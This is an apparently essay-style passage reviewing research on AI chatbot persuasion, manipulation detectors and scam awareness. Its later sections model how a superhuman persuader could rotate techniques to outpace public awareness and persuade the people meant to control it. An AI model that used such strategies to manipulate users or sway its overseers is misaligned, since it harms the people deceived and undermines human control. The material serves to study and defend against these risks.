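If awareness halved the viable share from 1 to 0.5 percent, the number of victims would fall by more than two-thirds, because many of the remaining viable people would no longer be worth the trouble of finding. When viable people are rarer still, Herley calculates that a tenfold drop in their number can cut the number of victims a thousandfold. The simple model of awareness assumes that victims fall only in proportion to the loss of effect, so it is too pessimistic for a fraud that takes work on each person.

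But if the swindler names Nigeria, awareness also makes it easier for him to pick out viable people, so he can profitably pursue a larger share of them. Whether publicity hurts him overall depends on which effect is larger, and working that out from the model requires real figures for v, G and C.

Herley did not test his explanation by sending out emails with and without the word Nigeria, and the swindlers may just copy one another's texts. flyingpenguin's blog post *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* calls Herley's argument a tautology and objects to the idea that victims are simply gullible. It argues that many are sure they can handle the situation and go ahead despite warnings from friends, family and banks. The Nagano fraud victims who had thought they could not be fooled fit this description. The objection is a good reason not to call the victims stupid, but Herley's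 argument about costs would hold whatever makes a person likely to pay.

Sextortion emails offer some indirect support for Herley's argument. Victims sent their money without any correspondence, so the spammers lost nothing if a sceptic read the message and had no reason to put anyone off. As Herley would predict, they tried to sound convincing and quoted real passwords. A swindler with software to hold his conversations would be in much the same position, and could also tell a more believable story about the money.

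New people also keep becoming vulnerable to old frauds as they open their first email account, become lonely, or fall into debt and start to hope for a windfall. In the model, newcomers who have never heard a warning have the same effect as people who forget one, so awareness stays below 100 percent even if nobody forgets. Herley suggests that people who fell for a Nigerian scam may be more likely to fall for a "fraud funds recovery" scam, in which someone offers to get their lost money back. If he is right, even losing money to one scam gives little protection against a closely related one.

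### How fast defenders can answer a rumour

Rumours about a dramatic event can spread much faster than the model's warnings. In July 2024 a gunman shot at Donald Trump during a campaign rally. Within a week, half of a representative sample of Americans had heard that the shooting was staged, and 38 percent had heard that Democratic operatives had planned it (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*). About one in nine believed each story. Refutations that take experts a month to write would reach most of these people too late.

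Language models can reduce the time it takes to write prebunks. In *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024) tested prebunks that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written against five rumours about American elections, such as the claim that hacked machines changed the results. The researchers gave the model an article promoting a rumour and facts from the US government's cybersecurity agency, and asked for a reply that would prepare readers for the rumour. They revised their instructions until the model's prebunk on voter fraud needed no editing, then used the same instructions for the other four rumours.

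In August 2024, 4,293 registered voters read either one of these prebunks or an article about remote work. Everyone then read an article promoting the rumour, adapted from the right-wing news site Breitbart. On a scale from 0 to 10, average confidence in the rumour rose from 4.89 to 5.32 among voters without a prebunk and fell from 4.85 to 4.78 among those with one. WashU, where one of the researchers works, reports the published estimates as a gain of 0.55 points immediately and 0.17 points a week later.

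Forgetting may explain only part of that drop. The 0.55 points measure how far the prebunk blocked the influence of an article that people had just read. As the article's influence faded among voters who hadn't seen the prebunk, the gap would have narrowed even if the other voters remembered the prebunk perfectly. To measure how long the protection lasted, the researchers would have had to show people a new article after a week.

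Voters who read the prebunks also became more confident in true facts about elections, and this lasted at least a week, so the prebunks did more than make people suspicious. These voters were also slightly more confident than the others (by 0.19 points) that votes would be counted accurately across the country, though that gain was gone after a week. The prebunks helped most against the more persuasive articles. The article about ineligible names on voter rolls raised confidence in the rumour by 1.01 points among voters who had not read the prebunk and by 0.05 among those who had. Another article, on vote totals that shift after election day, did not convince voters, and the prebunk against it had no effect.

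Linegar and colleagues conclude that prebunks written without human review work as well as reviewed ones. Their experiment supports this only weakly, because the reviewed and unreviewed prebunks dealt with different rumours, and each rumour had only a fifth of the participants. They also planned to test for transfer, meaning whether a prebunk against one rumour lowered belief in the others, but they left the result out of the paper for lack of space.

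However quickly a model can write, someone still has to notice the rumour and know the facts. The model worked from a finished article promoting each rumour, so it could not have started before the rumour existed. It also relied on a government web page that refuted common election rumours, and that page has since been taken offline. Rumours also change. *Charlie Kirk's assassination, one year later* (Putterman, 2026) describes how false claims about the killing of the American conservative activist in September 2025 grew over the following year from confused early rumours, such as the claim that it was staged, into complex stories.

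### A chatbot for events in progress

DebunkBot had already reduced belief in old conspiracy theories, for which decades of refutations exist. Costello and colleagues also tested a chatbot in the first days after an event, when there were few facts to cite. They ran one experiment 3 to 11 days after the shooting at Trump and another 6 to 8 days after Kirk's death, with a total of 1,514 Americans who held a conspiracy theory about the event. Participants described their theory and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk with the chatbot about it, read a list of 15 established facts, or debate with a chatbot whether cats or dogs make better companions.

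The conversations took seven minutes on average. After both events, people who talked with DebunkBot lost about 7 points more confidence in their theory than people who talked about pets (d = 0.38 and 0.37). The list of facts reduced confidence by only about 1 point. After the shooting at Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, DebunkBot used fewer facts than it had against old theories. It focused more on what nobody yet knew, on reliable sources and on questions such as what evidence would change the person's mind. After Kirk's death, when more was known, it argued much as it did against old theories.

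The chatbot was fast and meant to correct false beliefs, but it also introduced errors. In 34 conversations in the second experiment, it wrongly told people that Kirk had not been murdered, presumably because the killing happened after the model was trained. The researchers kept these conversations in the analysis, and leaving them out did not substantially change the immediate results.

The experiments also can't show that people became better judges. The chatbot had instructions to argue against conspiracy theories about the event, and nobody measured whether people would also have dropped a true suspicion. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that some events involve real conspiracies, and that people could use the same method to spread conspiracy theories.

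The evidence is mixed on whether the conversation helped people with later events. Two months after the first shooting, police caught another armed man near Trump. The researchers surveyed 270 of the original believers, and those who had talked with DebunkBot had about half the odds of believing that the truth about this second event would stay hidden from most people. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers asked 872 believers about an attack on a church in Michigan, and the earlier conversation made no significant difference (0.5 points out of 100). The two attempts on Trump's life had far more in common than Kirk's death and the church attack, so the benefit may carry over only to similar events. But with one success and one failure, the difference could also be chance.

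### Delivery and word of mouth

Both experiments recruited participants who would read the article or finish the conversation, while a public campaign has to find such people among everyone else. On Instagram, only about 12 percent of the users reached by the advert on emotional manipulation watched at least half of it. Suppose a campaign reaches a quarter of the unaware population each month (an invented figure) and 12 percent of those people watch and learn. Then a is 3 percent. With d at 5 percent, awareness settles at 38 percent, and the technique keeps 82 percent of its effect. Writing the advert in a minute instead of a month would let the campaign start sooner, but awareness would settle at the same level.

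A warning can also travel without a campaign if people tell each other. Suppose that each aware person warns b others a month, chosen at random. Only the unaware among them learn anything, so the monthly change in awareness becomes:

bx(1 − x) − dx

This is the equation for a disease that people can catch again after recovering. If b is smaller than d, people forget the warning faster than they pass it on, and awareness dies out. If b is larger, awareness settles at 1 − d/b. With d at 5 percent and b at 0.15 (each aware person warns someone about once every seven months), awareness settles at 67 percent, as in the starting example.

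If 1 percent of people know about the technique at the start, awareness takes about 42 months to get halfway, compared with 4.6 months in the starting example, because at first hardly anyone can pass the warning on. If a campaign has already reached 20 percent, word of mouth takes only about 8.5 months to get there. A short campaign when the technique is publicly exposed may therefore be worth more than the same effort spread over years.

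People take personal contacts seriously as sources. In the days after a gunman shot at Trump, researchers surveyed 2,765 people about the conspiracy theories in circulation. Nieman Lab reports that belief in them was associated with personal relationships, not with reliance on social media. That finding concerns rumours, and people may enjoy passing on warnings less than conspiracy theories.

The equation also assumes that everyone is equally likely to talk to everyone else. Real people mostly talk to the same few friends and relatives, so a warning can go round a well-informed family several times and never reach a widow who talks to almost nobody. She would also have hardly anyone to ask when a swindler calls.

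## Resisting AI persuaders: what experiments show so far

Most experiments on resistance have used fixed messages, such as headlines, emails and adverts. A chatbot, by contrast, can answer each person's objections within seconds. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether warnings and training help people resist chatbots, and nearly all the results date from 2026.

### How well chatbots persuade

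*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 participants. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or a chatbot without being told which, and rated their agreement again. Conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political subject. The chatbots were versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, instructed to persuade by giving information.

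The researchers sought out skilled human persuaders. They held a tournament among 1,154 members of the public and invited back roughly the top tenth. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them for about eight hours of preparation. They also hired 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The best persuaders in each group, except the ordinary members of the public, could win up to £1,000.

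Chatbots moved opinions by about 13 points more than the non-political chat did. The table shows how the human groups compared.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinions | Chatbots' lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

In the fourth experiment, canvassers and a chatbot asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the chatbot by 21.3 pence.

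To test whether humans could catch up by studying the chatbots, researchers gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the chatbot that had beaten them, see how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person's opinion, and read what the chatbot would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54 percent more fact-checkable claims per conversation, but they were only 1.0 point more persuasive, which could easily be chance. They trailed the chatbots in the same round of the experiment by 6.0 points before the coaching and by 4.1 after it.

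Limiting the chatbots' speed and length worked better. Debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while a chatbot sent 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held chatbots to the debaters' length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.7). The chatbots were still as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters, so these limits alone would not make people safe from them.

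The comparison may slightly favor the chatbots. The human persuaders could not paste in prepared text, which a campaign worker might do. They were also strangers to the people they talked to, and a friend or family doctor might be more persuasive.

### Many claims and little checking

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the chatbots' lead to the number of fact-checkable claims they made. A program picked out these claims in each conversation and checked them on the web. Chatbots made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of persuaders, some human and some AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasiveness between groups. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, people and chatbots did not clearly differ in how persuasive they were.

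This evidence is partly correlational, because the researchers limited the length and speed of messages, not the number of claims directly. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words, but the data can't show why messages with more claims are more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that appeals to a particular person. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case. If so, they could perhaps learn to stop being impressed by quantity, but nobody has tested a lesson that teaches this.

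False claims did not put people off, which makes claim density matter more. They were about as persuasive as accurate claims, and as strongly associated with people feeling they had learned a lot. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. This is a crude measure of discernment, since people gave one overall impression after the conversation, and they might have judged better if asked about each claim. But 37 claims in 14 minutes is one every 23 seconds, which leaves little time to look anything up.

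Knowing about the issue beforehand helped somewhat. The chatbots' lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more and 7.0 among those who knew less.

Long, fast messages may also leave people less time to think of objections. That would fit the forewarning research, in which keeping people busy removed the benefit of a warning. But opinions that people adopt without much thought usually fade sooner, and the chatbots' effect did not fade faster than the human persuaders'.

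### What is left after months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the policy experiments, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among these people, the chatbots' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (the true figure is probably between 0.4 and 3.3). The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. People who had been asked to donate received a new £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the chatbot nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

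Most of the change in opinion disappeared even though the participants received no warning, training or correction. This differs from technique wear-out, because the participants had presumably not learned to resist, and a second conversation might have moved them just as far as the first. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations make an effect last longer or grow.

The fading of persuasive effects protects people only from persuaders who need a lasting change of mind. It doesn't protect them from a campaign that reaches voters the evening before an election, or from a scammer who wants a bank transfer during the conversation.

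### A short warning beforehand

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking with a chatbot about politics, some participants read a short warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side. The chatbot then argued against the participant's view, or for a randomly chosen side if the participant had no strong view.

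In the first experiment, 1,992 participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, and the warning reduced the shift in their opinions by 1.81 points out of 100. In the second, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, and the same warning reduced the shift by 3.23 points, a borderline significant result. Taken together, the warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1 percent, with an interval of 36.8 to 59.5 percent.

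The figure of one half depends somewhat on the calculation. Orchinik and Rand averaged the percentage reductions for each topic. When they averaged in points instead, warnings reduced the shift by 2.06 points, compared with an average shift of 8.42 points without a warning, which suggests a reduction of about a quarter. The two averages weight the topics differently, so the quarter is no better an estimate than the half. Some of the 8.42 points may not have been persuasion at all. People who happen to give an extreme answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time. Because the chatbot argued against people's first answers, this change would look like persuasion, but a warning could not have prevented it.

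Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would argue for. This had no detectable benefit beyond that of the general warning (a reduction of 3.50 points, compared with 3.23 for the general warning alone). One likely reason is that people can tell which side a chatbot is on after a message or two. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a modest extra benefit.

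The warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI in general (0.83 points out of 100). This is encouraging, because a warning that made people distrust every chatbot would also make them less willing to accept good advice. But Orchinik and Rand tested the warning only on chatbots instructed to persuade, so they can't tell whether warned people would still listen to one that gave a balanced account. They recommend studying this next.

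Participants read the warning just before the conversation and were not followed up, so the result shows only its immediate effect. In an earlier experiment, an inoculation video without an immediate test afterwards lost its effect within two days, and a paragraph about chatbots may fade as quickly. The topics were contested political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, so a warning might work better or worse against a chatbot that gives false facts or asks for money. Orchinik and Rand's paper is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed.

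### Knowing the source and knowing the intent

Governments and companies have shown more interest in labelling AI-written text than in warnings of this kind. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested such labels on messages about public policy. Readers saw a label saying the writer was an AI, a label saying the writer was human, or no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average. Of the people who saw a label, 94.6 percent believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on their opinions, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they meant to share it.

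The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models (2024)* reports mixed results from earlier experiments. In one, people found arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI, especially compared with the same arguments labeled as coming from a human expert. In another, people thought less of a source once they knew it was an AI, but were just as willing to use its advice.

A label identifies the source of a message, while Orchinik and Rand's warning described a possible intent behind it. Suppose a woman reads a text against rent control and learns that an AI wrote it. She has no particular reason to doubt it, and may even trust it more because an AI doesn't own rental property. If she learns that a landlords' association instructed the AI to change her mind, she has reason to wonder what the text left out. In the Persuasion Knowledge Model, the first fact is agent knowledge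 and the second is persuasion knowledge.

This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested a label and a warning against the same persuader. The two experiments also differed in other ways, since the labels came with a single written message and the warnings came before a conversation. Some evidence also suggests that a brief statement of intent is not enough. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a shopping experiment in which a chatbot promoted sponsored products. Fewer than one in four people noticed that it was steering them, and marking the products as "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce its influence. Orchinik and Rand's warning may have worked better because it explained that a chatbot can mislead by showing one side of an issue, which gave people something to look for.

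### Learning how a model is trained

People might also resist better if they understood where a chatbot's words come from. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMimic with 274 Americans. LLMimic is a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which the user plays a language model in training. The user first guesses the next word in a text, as a model does when it learns from large amounts of writing. The user then copies the style of example answers, and finally chooses between two acceptable answers and finds out which one earns the higher reward. Users also write a persuasive message about losing weight and see how a model can use emotion and personal details to persuade people.

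Some people did a tutorial, while a comparison group watched a video on the history of AI. Everyone then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to charity, one tried to get money by any means, and one recommended hotels and favoured some of them. The odds of being persuaded were 42 percent lower among people who had done the tutorial. If half of the people without the tutorial had agreed, about 37 percent of those with it would have done so. The true reduction in the odds could be anywhere from about 4 to 65 percent. Nobody lost real money, and the experiment did not test people again later.

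The tutorial raised people's scores on a questionnaire about their understanding of AI, but people with higher scores were no harder to persuade. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, so lower trust doesn't explain the effect either. The examples of persuasion may have produced most of the effect, which would make the tutorial an elaborate version of Orchinik and Rand's warning.

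People who had done the tutorial also agreed less often to the charity's request, so it seems to have made them more resistant in general. Their judgement may have improved too. Among those who agreed to pay, tutorial users promised more to the charity than the others did ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot that requested money for nothing ($43 against $61). But these averages come from small groups, and the money was imaginary.

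### Warnings during the conversation

People don't have to remember a warning that appears during the conversation. Smith and colleagues tested the final version of their tool DISARM, which tags a chatbot's manipulative replies, on 488 people who wanted advice. The chatbot had a hidden harmful goal, such as nudging someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. People without the tool moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's goal, and people with it moved 3.3 points, a reduction of 78 percent (d = 0.50).

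These people noticed the manipulation and mostly resisted it. They trusted the chatbot's good intentions much less (3.5 against 5.0 on a scale from 1 to 7) and found its advice more biased. Their intention to follow the advice also fell, though by less than their opinion of the chatbot. Few of them challenged it openly. Smith and colleagues classified all 1,927 messages from users of the tool and found that 40.5 percent offered no resistance, 28.4 percent disputed the chatbot's claims, and only 4.6 percent questioned its motives. People who went along more often also moved further towards the chatbot's goal. Those who accused it of having an agenda did not move reliably less than others, but people chose their own replies, so this doesn't show what effect an accusation has.

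The 78 percent is probably close to the best that such a tool can do, because DISARM got the tactics from the chatbot itself. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote down which manipulative tactic it was about to use, and DISARM passed this on to the user. A real manipulator would not disclose its tactics, so a tool would have to identify them from the conversation alone. Smith and colleagues also tried this. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A language model's labels hardly matched theirs (0.01 to 0.11).

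Another weakness is that every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative, so a tool that tagged replies at random might also have reduced the chatbots' influence, just by making people suspicious. Some people may also have guessed that the researchers wanted them to say they had not changed their minds.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues' AI Watchdog had to find the manipulation by itself. A separate language model read each of the chatbot's replies, and a cartoon dog on the screen barked when the model found something suspicious. The model classified about four in five replies correctly, judged against the script that set when the chatbot should manipulate. Nearly a third of the barks were for replies with no scripted manipulation.

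Despite the false alarms, the dog's warnings led people to follow fewer of the chatbot's recommendations when they could dismiss the warnings. For example, the chatbot recommended a hotel that cost more and had worse reviews than another nearby. Half of the people without help chose it, compared with 13 percent of those with the dog. Other participants had to write a reply to each warning before they could continue. They followed 63.0 percent of the recommendations, more than people who could dismiss the warnings and fewer than people without help, but neither difference was statistically significant. Requiring a reply did not improve on a simple reminder, and it may have annoyed people.

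People who used the dog resisted the manipulation but flagged no more of it than people without help. Perhaps the bark made them look at the choice again, for example by comparing the two hotels' prices. This result resembles the phishing experiments in which a plain reminder worked about as well as a lesson. People can also notice manipulation without resisting it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which people correctly saw that a chatbot was steering them towards a product and still often chose it.

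Software could detect manipulation in the AI Watchdog experiment but not in Smith and colleagues', probably because AI Watchdog's chatbot was blatant. It claimed, for example, to remember the smell of bread in Paris, and human judges agreed well on which of its replies were manipulative. Smith and colleagues had deliberately made their chatbot subtler, because people in their interviews had seen through an earlier version without help. They also used a list of 17 tactics, compared with AI Watchdog's five. A detector may therefore work best on manipulation that people have some chance of noticing themselves.

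Even in the AI Watchdog experiment, people flagged flattery only 4 percent of the time. They followed the recommendations that came with it 77 percent of the time, more than for any other tactic.

### Chatbots that argue for conspiracy theories

DebunkBot showed that a chatbot can talk people out of conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots can also talk people into them, in experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about and was then randomly assigned to a chatbot that argued for it or one that argued against it. The chatbots were allowed to lie except where the table notes otherwise.

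| Chatbot | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
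| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

On average, the truth had no clear advantage when the chatbots could lie. Grok 4's claims were false about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6's, yet it raised belief almost as much. This agrees with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that people could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. In the first experiment, people whose chatbot misled them rated its arguments as stronger and gained more trust in AI than people whose chatbot corrected them. One sign in favour of the truth is that belief moved by at least 40 points for 16 percent of the people who heard arguments against a theory, compared with 7 percent of those who heard arguments for it.

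People who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, while frequent users of AI moved less. Frequent users may have learned from experience how chatbots go wrong, or they may have been different to begin with.

Telling the chatbot to use only accurate claims cut the gain in belief by about two-thirds and hardly affected its ability to argue against theories. In about 15 percent of conversations, the chatbot did not really argue for the theory and often ended up arguing against it. Without that instruction, GPT-5.2 still mostly argued against the theories researchers told it to promote, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

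Accurate claims can still mislead. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory rose by 10.7 points with the unrestricted GPT-4o and by 5.1 points with the version told to be accurate. Like the pension adviser, the chatbot presented true facts in a way that suggested a false conclusion.

People were more careful about what they would tell others. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. The proportion willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after a chatbot argued against it. That proportion rose by only 8.8 points after Claude Opus 4.6 argued for the theory, and by less or not at all after other models did. Perhaps people worry about their reputation when they are unsure of their facts. If the same pattern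 holds for real posts, false beliefs from chatbots should spread less by word of mouth than corrections do.

### Correcting the damage

At the end of the conspiracy experiments, the researchers told people that the chatbot had misled them, and a second chatbot refuted the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its level before the first conversation. With the standard GPT-4o, it fell by 15.4 points, to about 3 below the starting level. This correction worked much better than McGuire's refutation after an attack, which restored a belief only to about its old level, though people in the conspiracy experiments had been unsure about the theories from the start.

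These were very good conditions for a correction. It came within minutes, before the new belief could settle, and the second chatbot answered the claims the person had just read. She also learned that the first chatbot was trying to mislead her, which may have helped as much as the facts did. Someone who talks privately with a manipulative chatbot at home might never find out that anything needs correcting. There would also be less to refute if the chatbot used only true facts.

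## Whether a superhuman persuader could keep ahead of what people learn

A persuader better than any human could change its approach whenever people caught on. The argument that people would still catch up is that every use of a technique shows it to someone, and sooner or later somebody describes it in public. People who know the description then recognise the technique when they meet it and resist it. Since techniques fall into a few kinds, resistance to one also protects against others like it. On this view, a persuader that kept changing techniques would eventually run out of new ones.

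Each of these steps holds for some techniques, such as the accident story in Japan, but each also has a hard case in which it may fail.

### Hard cases for the argument

The police in Japan learned of the accident story because thousands of families reported nearly the same call. If a chatbot talks privately with one woman and builds its case around her particular worries, nobody else has a chance to notice. She may not notice either, because her view of a pension reform can shift by 13 points without any money going missing.

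Manipulation is hard to keep private on a large scale. Suppose that one target in 10,000 notices something wrong and reports it (an invented figure). If the chatbot talks to 10,000 people, the chance of at least one report is 63 percent, compared with 0.2 percent if it talks to 20. Mass campaigns therefore tend to be exposed more often than small ones. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that a small campaign may be enough, since an AI able to win over the head of an AI company would have subtler ways to gain influence than persuading the public. It adds that such people expect AI to turn out well and favour what they helped to create. Their colleagues and rivals might notice a strange decision, but they would have to trace it back to a conversation they never saw.

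Exposing a persuasion technique can also fail to help people recognise manipulation. Hackenburg and colleagues report that chatbots persuade mainly by making many factual claims quickly, but knowing this doesn't help a listener pick out the dishonest chatbot, because a good teacher also gives many facts. The technique is still powerful. In their study, 48 percent of participants who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to a chatbot, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

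People can still counter a flood of ordinary reasons. Orchinik and Rand reduced the shift in opinion by warning people that the chatbot might be giving only one side, without identifying any trick. Limits on speed and length also removed the chatbots' lead over debaters, and such limits work even for people who have learned nothing about manipulation. Neither defence fits the argument that people resist a technique because they recognise it.

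People who recognise a technique do not always resist it, and some who understood dark patterns still gave in to them. A persuader can make matters worse by warning its targets against its critics first. For example, a chatbot could tell a user that journalists will soon call it manipulative, then give a weak version of their charge and answer it. The chatbot would be using McGuire's refutational defence to protect its own influence. When a real warning reached the user, she would recognise a manipulation technique but think the journalists were using it.

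The AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, expects ideological movements to use AI on their own followers in this way, to strengthen their resistance to rivals. The AI safety researcher Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, describes how this could lead people who fear manipulation by another side's AI to let themselves and their children see only content that fits their ideology. In the extreme case, groups would become completely isolated from each other.

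Such a defence may protect people less well against arguments the chatbot hasn't refuted, so critics do best with a point it never mentioned. But a very capable persuader would leave few points unmentioned. Who reaches people first probably matters a good deal.

The hardest case for transfer is a campaign that ends before anyone learns from it. If chatbots spend the last three days before an election talking to undecided voters, researchers will still be reading transcripts when the votes are counted. What the public learns can help only at the next election, and only if it protects against the technique used then. The evidence that resistance transfers to a new argument or a new example of a familiar technique is much stronger than the evidence that it transfers to a different technique.

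Lists of manipulation techniques are short, partly because their headings are broad. Bad News teaches six techniques, AI Watchdog looked for five, and Smith and colleagues' tool used 17. If we said that all manipulation exploits fear, hope or trust, no technique would ever count as new. But knowing that wouldn't help a pensioner recognise that a caller who sounds like her son is exploiting her trust.

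### A persuader that changes techniques

The population model can show how much a persuader gains by changing techniques. Suppose again that each month 10 percent of unaware people learn of a technique (a) and 5 percent of aware people forget it (d), and that awareness removes 48 percent of its effect. If a persuader keeps using one technique, the technique's effect eventually falls to 68 percent of its original size.

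Now suppose that the persuader drops each technique after T months for one that is equally strong and unknown to everyone. Awareness starts from zero each time, and its average over those T months is:

a/(a + d) × [1 − (1 − e^(−kT))/(kT)], where k = a + d

If the persuader changes tactics monthly, average awareness is 4.8 percent and the persuader keeps about 98 percent of its effect. If it changes tactics every two years, average awareness is 49 percent and it keeps about 77 percent.

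These figures assume no transfer. To include it, suppose that each time the persuader changes technique, a share s of the people who knew the old technique recognise the new one at once, while the rest have to learn again. The table shows how much of the effect the persuader keeps in the long run.

| How often the technique changes | No transfer (s = 0) | Half (s = 0.5) | Nine-tenths (s = 0.9) | Full transfer (s = 1) |
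|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every month | 98% | 94% | 81% | 68% |
| Every six months | 89% | 81% | 71% | 68% |
| Every two years | 77% | 72% | 69% | 68% |

With full transfer, the persuader gains nothing by changing tactics, however often it does so. With half transfer, changing tactics every month works almost as well for the persuader as it would with no transfer, because each change leaves half of the aware people unaware of the new tactic, and a month is too short for awareness to recover. So moderate transfer protects a population well against a persuader that changes tactics slowly, but poorly against one that changes them quickly.

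The table may understate how much partial transfer helps people. Someone who has met five versions of the false deadline probably recognises the sixth more easily than she recognised the second. If so, a persuader that changed only the version would teach people the pattern, and s would rise over time. On the other hand, the model assumes that public exposure comes on the first day. If it comes three months after first use and the technique changes every six months, the persuader keeps about 97 percent without transfer, instead of 89.

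The persuader also needs a supply of techniques, though later ones can be weaker than the first. With monthly changes and no transfer, a replacement is worth using if it is at least 70 percent as strong, because sticking with the old technique leaves only 68 percent of the effect. The supply can also be limited, because people forget. A persuader that rotates monthly through six techniques, as many as Bad News teaches, keeps about 88 percent of the effect if there is no transfer and nobody teaches people about a technique while it is out of use. With 17 techniques, it keeps about 95 percent. Campaigns that taught people about all the techniques continuously would reduce either figure to 68 percent, so defenders have good reason to keep warning about techniques that seem to have died out.

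How fast an AI could find new techniques is much harder to say. Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour for 30 million ten-minute conversations with an AI, after which they would report their opinions. Suppose these opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points and the developer wants to detect a difference of 2 points between two techniques (both figures are invented). The usual formula for planning experiments gives about 1,570 conversations per technique for each comparison, so the budget would pay for some 9,500 comparisons. Kokotajlo argues that some ways of persuading people work only after more refinement on similar targets than any human has had the time or data to do.

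Testing selects among candidates, though, and it may mostly produce better wording for techniques that people already know. Barnes pointed out that a rating given straight after a conversation is a poor training signal, because it measures neither lasting belief nor action. In the experiments so far, chatbots have beaten human experts by presenting large numbers of facts, which is a familiar technique. These experiments therefore have not shown the ability that the no-transfer column describes.

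### Persuasion as an early route to power

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in a 2023 post that he expected superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence (cited in Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025, *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*). If he is right, AI could influence elections, or the people meant to control it, while it is still fairly limited in other ways.

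Barnes gave reasons to expect AI to become highly persuasive before it can make long-term strategic plans. Persuading someone takes minutes or hours, so developers can train a system with plenty of quick feedback, whereas running a company requires plans that last months. She described three systems that would matter. The first could talk to someone who knows it may be lying and, half the time, become the source they trust most for the next few days. The second is a companion that influences its user about as much as a charismatic partner would. The third is an assistant so useful in daily life that its user also relies on it for questions they can't check. She gave these systems a 15, 30 and 30 percent chance, respectively, of being possible at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans, and called these numbers very made-up. She thought the danger from persuasion was perhaps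 a tenth of the danger from AI systems that seek power for themselves.

Kokotajlo is often on the alarmed side of such debates, but he expected persuasion tools and defences against them to improve together gradually. He worried that even a modest loss of judgement across society would make it worse at noticing and solving problems, including how to control AI. He gave a 5 percent chance that this mattered more than AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

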